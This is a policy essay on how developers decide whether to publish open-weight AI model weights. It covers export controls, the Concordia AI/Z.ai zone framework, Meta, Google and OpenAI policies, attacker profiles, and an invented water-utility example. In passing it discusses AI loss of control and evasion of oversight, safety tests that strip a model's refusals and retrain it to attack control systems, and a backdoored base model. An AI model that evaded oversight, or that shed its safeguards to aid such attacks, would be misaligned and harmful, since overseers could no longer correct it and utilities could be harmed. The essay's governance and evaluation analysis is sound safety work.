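*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) points out that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, accepts that a developer loses control once it publishes weights, but concludes that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

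MacCarthy suggests that American law could still apply to platforms such as Hugging Face, which distribute the weights, and to the cloud companies whose servers run them. He concedes that a ban would not reach foreign companies beyond American jurisdiction, so he wants an agreement with China. But he argues that a ban can be useful even if some people break it, as with bans on guns and child pornography.

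Cloud companies offer a promising way to control the largest models, because few people own servers that can run them. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking, but the rule never took effect. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that don't work and focusing on the companies that provide access to models. Neither approach would do much about a small model that runs on a gaming graphics card or an attacker who uses a foreign or hijacked server.

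Governments can also try to slow the developers of rival models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) summarises Anthropic's proposals as tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones. The first two could lengthen the delay that withholding weights creates, but they would also protect Anthropic from competition.

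Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that three years of chip controls did not stop Chinese developers from narrowing the gap. That doesn't show the controls had no effect, because the gap might have closed faster without them. In Webster's account, Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other companies run the models for them. Chip controls may therefore slow Chinese developers while giving them another reason to publish.

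### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be what leading open developers do when others hold back. So far, restraint by closed developers hasn't stopped them from releasing weights. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, and over the next five months open developers released the weights of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These releases might have come sooner without Anthropic's example, but nobody has shown this.

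For these three models, the wait between first access or announcement and the release of the weights was 3 days, 11 days and about two weeks. The increase is consistent with open developers becoming more cautious, but also with the simpler explanation that more capable models take longer to test, whatever other companies do.

Researchers could separate these explanations by recording when each developer finishes training a model, first gives anyone access and publishes the weights. If developers are following one another, the gaps between these dates should lengthen after a prominent company withholds a model, even for new models that are no more dangerous than the last. Developers' internal records might also show whether a rival's decision contributed to a delay. The strongest evidence of influence would be a leading open developer keeping a finished model's weights private for safety reasons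 after a competitor had done the same, and continuing to do so while it could have gained customers by publishing.

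## How a developer decides on a release

A developer's rules on origin and its rules on release work best as one procedure that starts with origin. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a detailed framework for the release decision.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues began with a general framework for advanced AI that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. To adapt it to open weights, they replaced rules that work only while the developer controls the model, such as checking customers' identities or filtering answers, with measures that take effect before release or that others, such as hosting platforms, can carry out. Their framework covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models, so it doesn't apply to most releases.

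The developer considers four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm with it, from criminals to careless users to the model's own faults.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible.
- Societal resilience: how well people can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example by repairing software or screening DNA orders.

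Together, the first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. Tse and colleagues provide no formula and want developers to make one overall judgement. They accept that whether a model is safe to publish may depend on how well prepared a society is. But published weights become available in every country at once, so a developer should probably judge resilience by the places least able to cope.

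The threshold is lower for open weights because publication makes three of the dimensions worse. The developer no longer controls where the model runs, can't choose who uses it, and has to assess what a skilled attacker could train it to do. By contrast, the owner of a hosted model can assess the whole service with its filters in place. In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test. A hosted model capable of 70 points might stay below that level because its filters limit users to 50 points' worth of help. An open model that scores 50 as released might reach 65, above the danger level, after an attacker retrains it.

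The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Which models belong there | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have stripped of safeguards or trained for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, admit vetted users, or offer a hosted service while deciding about the weights |
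| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Tse and colleagues illustrate it with Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, but Z.ai eventually published the full weights. A staged release reduces the final risk only if the developer learns something along the way that could stop the full release, or if defenders use the time to prepare. A developer that adopts the framework should therefore write down in advance which findings would keep a model in the yellow zone.

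Z.ai helped write the standard by which its own releases would be judged. Three of the eight named contributors work there, and the standard's zones have no numerical boundaries, so a company has considerable freedom in deciding where its own model belongs. Tse and colleagues expect different organisations to reach different conclusions about the same model. Z.ai's record also gives some cause for concern. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking and biology tasks with dangerous uses, and the model refused none of them. But a company that wanted an easy standard would be unlikely to set lower danger thresholds for open weights than for closed ones. Z.ai also knows the practical problems of publishing a large model better than most outside experts.

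The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Tse and colleagues explain that they found no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely than closed release, and say they will add the risk if such evidence appears. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also treats loss of control as about equally likely under any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, but still counts it among its three areas of catastrophic risk.

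Even if open and hosted models are equally likely to evade oversight, a company that discovers the problem can turn off its hosted model but not copies on other people's machines. Tse and colleagues' framework also doesn't entirely omit loss of control, because the red lines they borrow from the older framework include it. A developer using the newer framework should therefore still test for it.

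### What other developers' policies allow

Meta's policy, now in its second version, treats "open release" as one of five ways to deploy a model. For each model, Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', and tests those as well. It then rates the new model's risk before adding safeguards. Meta rates a model "high" if it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and may deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". This condition should be hard to meet for open weights, since users can remove most safeguards, but in practice that depends on whether Meta tests the safeguards against people trying to remove them.

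Under Meta's earlier policy, two equally dangerous models might each have escaped the critical rating because the other existed. Meta has partly fixed this. The critical rating still requires that a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, but the high rating has no such condition. Meta also includes only catastrophes that people could not cause without general-purpose AI, so the baseline does not rise each time somebody releases another model.

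Google uses a less stable baseline. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google can still release a model with dangerous capabilities for misuse if the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge that risk, it considers what other public models offer. For example, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. Google also normally requires protection against theft of the weights. A company can't protect weights that it gives away, so Google waives this requirement if it judges that the benefits of open release "outweigh the risks". Google acknowledges that such assessments often involve subjective analysis.

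OpenAI's main policy is still its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI described the framework as the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It applied the framework to open weights when it released gpt-oss. OpenAI tested the model's worst case and compared it with existing open models, as Tse and colleagues also recommend, but this precedent binds the company less than a written rule would.

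Under all of these policies, the company that wants to publish a model also decides whether to allow it. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves deployment. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta announced an independent board structure for model releases in August. Meta also committed to publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model. Meta's policy requires it to update its published risk report when a closed model becomes open, so this release will test the policy.

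Few developers appear to test their open models in a way that suits open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had proposed four evaluation approaches for the particular risks of open weights (PE1 to PE4). Only one family met all four, and most met none. A family that met none may still be harmless, but outsiders have less reason to believe that it is.

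### Naming the attacker before the test

A developer that runs a worst-case test still has to decide what kind of attacker to assume. It must choose how many attempts the model gets at a task, perhaps five or a hundred, and a patient attacker with money can pay for a hundred. It must also choose whether the people in a trial are students or experienced biologists, since a model may help students a lot while barely helping the biologists.

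Zhang argues that developers should settle their assumptions about attackers before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer can dismiss a successful attacker as unrealistic after seeing the results. Two developers may also appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers, so their results can't be compared.

Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found little agreement about what kind of attacker to consider. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. For weapons, Amazon refers to a "non-subject matter expert". The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. Most of the detailed descriptions come from closed developers. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published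 little about attackers, although they have less chance to correct a mistake.

To make descriptions comparable, Zhang rates an attacker on six attributes. One of the worked examples is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology:

| Attribute | What it covers | The graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill at running and changing AI models | 2 of 5: can run a model independently |
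| Prior domain knowledge | Relevant expertise without AI's help | 3 of 5: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach |
| Organisational capacity | How many people take part and how they divide the work | 1 of 5: works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and materials already within reach | 2 of 4: can use a university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Money for anything else | 1 of 5: less than $1,000 |
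| Time horizon | Time spent, including preparation | 4 of 5: one to six months |

This person already knows the basic science, so a biology quiz would reveal little about how much the model helps. Zhang suggests testing whether it can help plan a long project, with doctoral or postdoctoral researchers standing in for the attacker. The attacker's budget also matters, because at the November 2026 median rental price, $1,000 pays for about 27 hours on a server that can run GLM-5.2, but nearly two months on a card that can run Muse Glimmer. A small model might therefore be more useful to this attacker than a much more capable large one.

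The example also shows how easily descriptions become inaccurate. Zhang describes the student as having minimal experience of AI beyond consumer apps, which fits level 1 for technical sophistication better than level 2. The difference matters for open weights because someone at level 1 needs a company to host the model, and that company could notice what they are doing.

Nobody has yet shown that Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project, improves release decisions. It also describes one attacker at a time, while Tse and colleagues are most concerned with how attackers help one another. A developer should therefore define at least two attackers, one who modifies the model and one who downloads the modified copy. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss test has far more money than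 that, but only one such group has to publish its modified model for poorer groups to use it.

### One developer's decision

Larkfield is an invented company, and all the figures in this example are made up. It has 150 employees and makes software for water utilities. It has trained an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters to find flaws in the programs that control pumps and valves. Small utilities want to run the model on their own machines because they don't want to send details of their systems to anyone else.

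Larkfield first checks where its base model came from. The file hashes match those the maker published, and the model's page lists a permissive licence, but it also lists an older model as the parent. Larkfield compares its base model's weights with the older model's and finds a clear match. The older model's licence requires every derivative to carry the same restrictions on use, so Larkfield will have to pass them on.

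Larkfield also finds in its records that a closed model wrote 30,000 of its 40,000 fine-tuning examples, under terms that forbid customers to train other models on the closed model's answers. Larkfield replaces those examples and retrains its own model. It was right to check this before the safety tests, because Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the training data change materially.

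Supporters of the three views on release would mostly agree so far, though they might differ over how suspicious to be of distillation. The industry letter that Microsoft published defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and check models, and proposes targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying. But Larkfield accepted the closed developer's terms, so it has to respect them whatever it thinks of distillation in general.

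Next, Larkfield defines two hypothetical attackers. One is a team of five with $200,000, six months and the skill to retrain the weights. The other is one person with $1,000 who downloads whatever the team shares. Larkfield's engineers play the team. They train away the model's refusals, teach it to attack control systems and give it 50 simulated tasks, of which it solves 21. After the same training, the best comparable public model solves 14.

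The difference is 14 percentage points, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. Larkfield extends the test to 200 tasks. Its own model solves 84 (42%) and the public one solves 56 (28%). The rates are unchanged, but the margin of error is now about 9 points, so Larkfield's model is very probably the better attacker.

The three views lead to different decisions here. Suppose Larkfield had set 40% as its danger threshold. Its model scored 42%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 49%. Someone who wants to withhold models above a threshold would keep the weights private because Larkfield can't rule out having crossed it. Someone who favours release by default would lean towards publishing because the company hasn't shown the danger to be unacceptable. They have the same test result but disagree about whether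 safety or danger has to be proven.

Someone who judges releases by their marginal risk would want to know the effects of the extra 14 points. Larkfield estimates that publishing would bring $12 million in benefits over a year and add $15 million in expected harm, for a net loss of $3 million. A hosted service for vetted utilities would bring $4 million in benefits and add $0.5 million in harm, for a net gain of $3.5 million. A gated download for 60 named utilities would bring $9 million in benefits. Its main danger is a leak, which would cause the same harm as publishing. If the chance of a leak is 20%, the expected harm is $3 million and the net gain is $6 million.

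Larkfield chooses the gated download, which fits the yellow zone. The choice depends heavily on the estimated chance of a leak, since the hosted service would be better if that chance were above about 37%. LLaMA leaked within a week under a similar arrangement, although Meta had far more applicants. Larkfield also decides when it would publish the weights. The expected harm from publication should fall as utilities repair their systems, and by the same arithmetic, publishing becomes the best option once that harm drops below $3.75 million a year. Fixing the figure now makes it harder for the company to pick a convenient one later.

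An advocate of open release might object that Larkfield has now made itself the judge of which utilities deserve protection, and that its calculation omits the value of not depending on one company. Supporters of a threshold would probably prefer the hosted service, because Özcan and colleagues would limit such downloads to credentialed researchers, and water utilities don't qualify. People who only want to delay release could accept Larkfield's plan to publish after the repairs, but those who want a permanent limit could not.

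Larkfield's chief executive and its head of security, who has no sales target to meet, must then both approve the decision with a signature and written reasons. Larkfield also pays an outside laboratory to repeat the tests. Such a laboratory's approval has a limited meaning. For example, the testing organisation METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss but did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights (METR, 2025). Supporters of a threshold might want a public body to be able to block the release, while supporters of open release would be more likely to demand written reasons for refusing to publish.

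After deciding, Larkfield signs each file and attaches a signed record. The record names the base model and its parent, includes both licences, and lists the training data and any models that helped write it. It also describes the two attackers and gives the worst-case scores. The company keeps the modified attack version and its training examples private, because they would save a real attacker most of the work. It could put a different hidden mark in each utility's copy, which might help it trace a leak. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

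The last part of the plan covers flaws found after release. Suppose a researcher discovers a backdoor in the base model in the third month. Larkfield's origin record shows at once which of its products are affected. The company stops downloads, warns the 60 utilities and the hosting platform, and sends a corrected version with a new signature. It asks each utility to confirm that it has switched, and assumes the old copy is still in use until it hears back. If Larkfield had published the weights openly, it would have no list of users to contact and would have to rely mainly on the corrected version. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a safer replacement can help make the old one obsolete.

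A replacement model works for a backdoor because the utilities want to get rid of the backdoor. It doesn't work if the researcher instead finds a cheap way to make the model much better at attacking water systems, because anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version. Larkfield can then only warn the utilities, help them repair the weaknesses the model exploits, and tell the authorities what to look for. To prepare for this, it should agree with the utilities before the first download on whom to call and which systems they would disconnect first.
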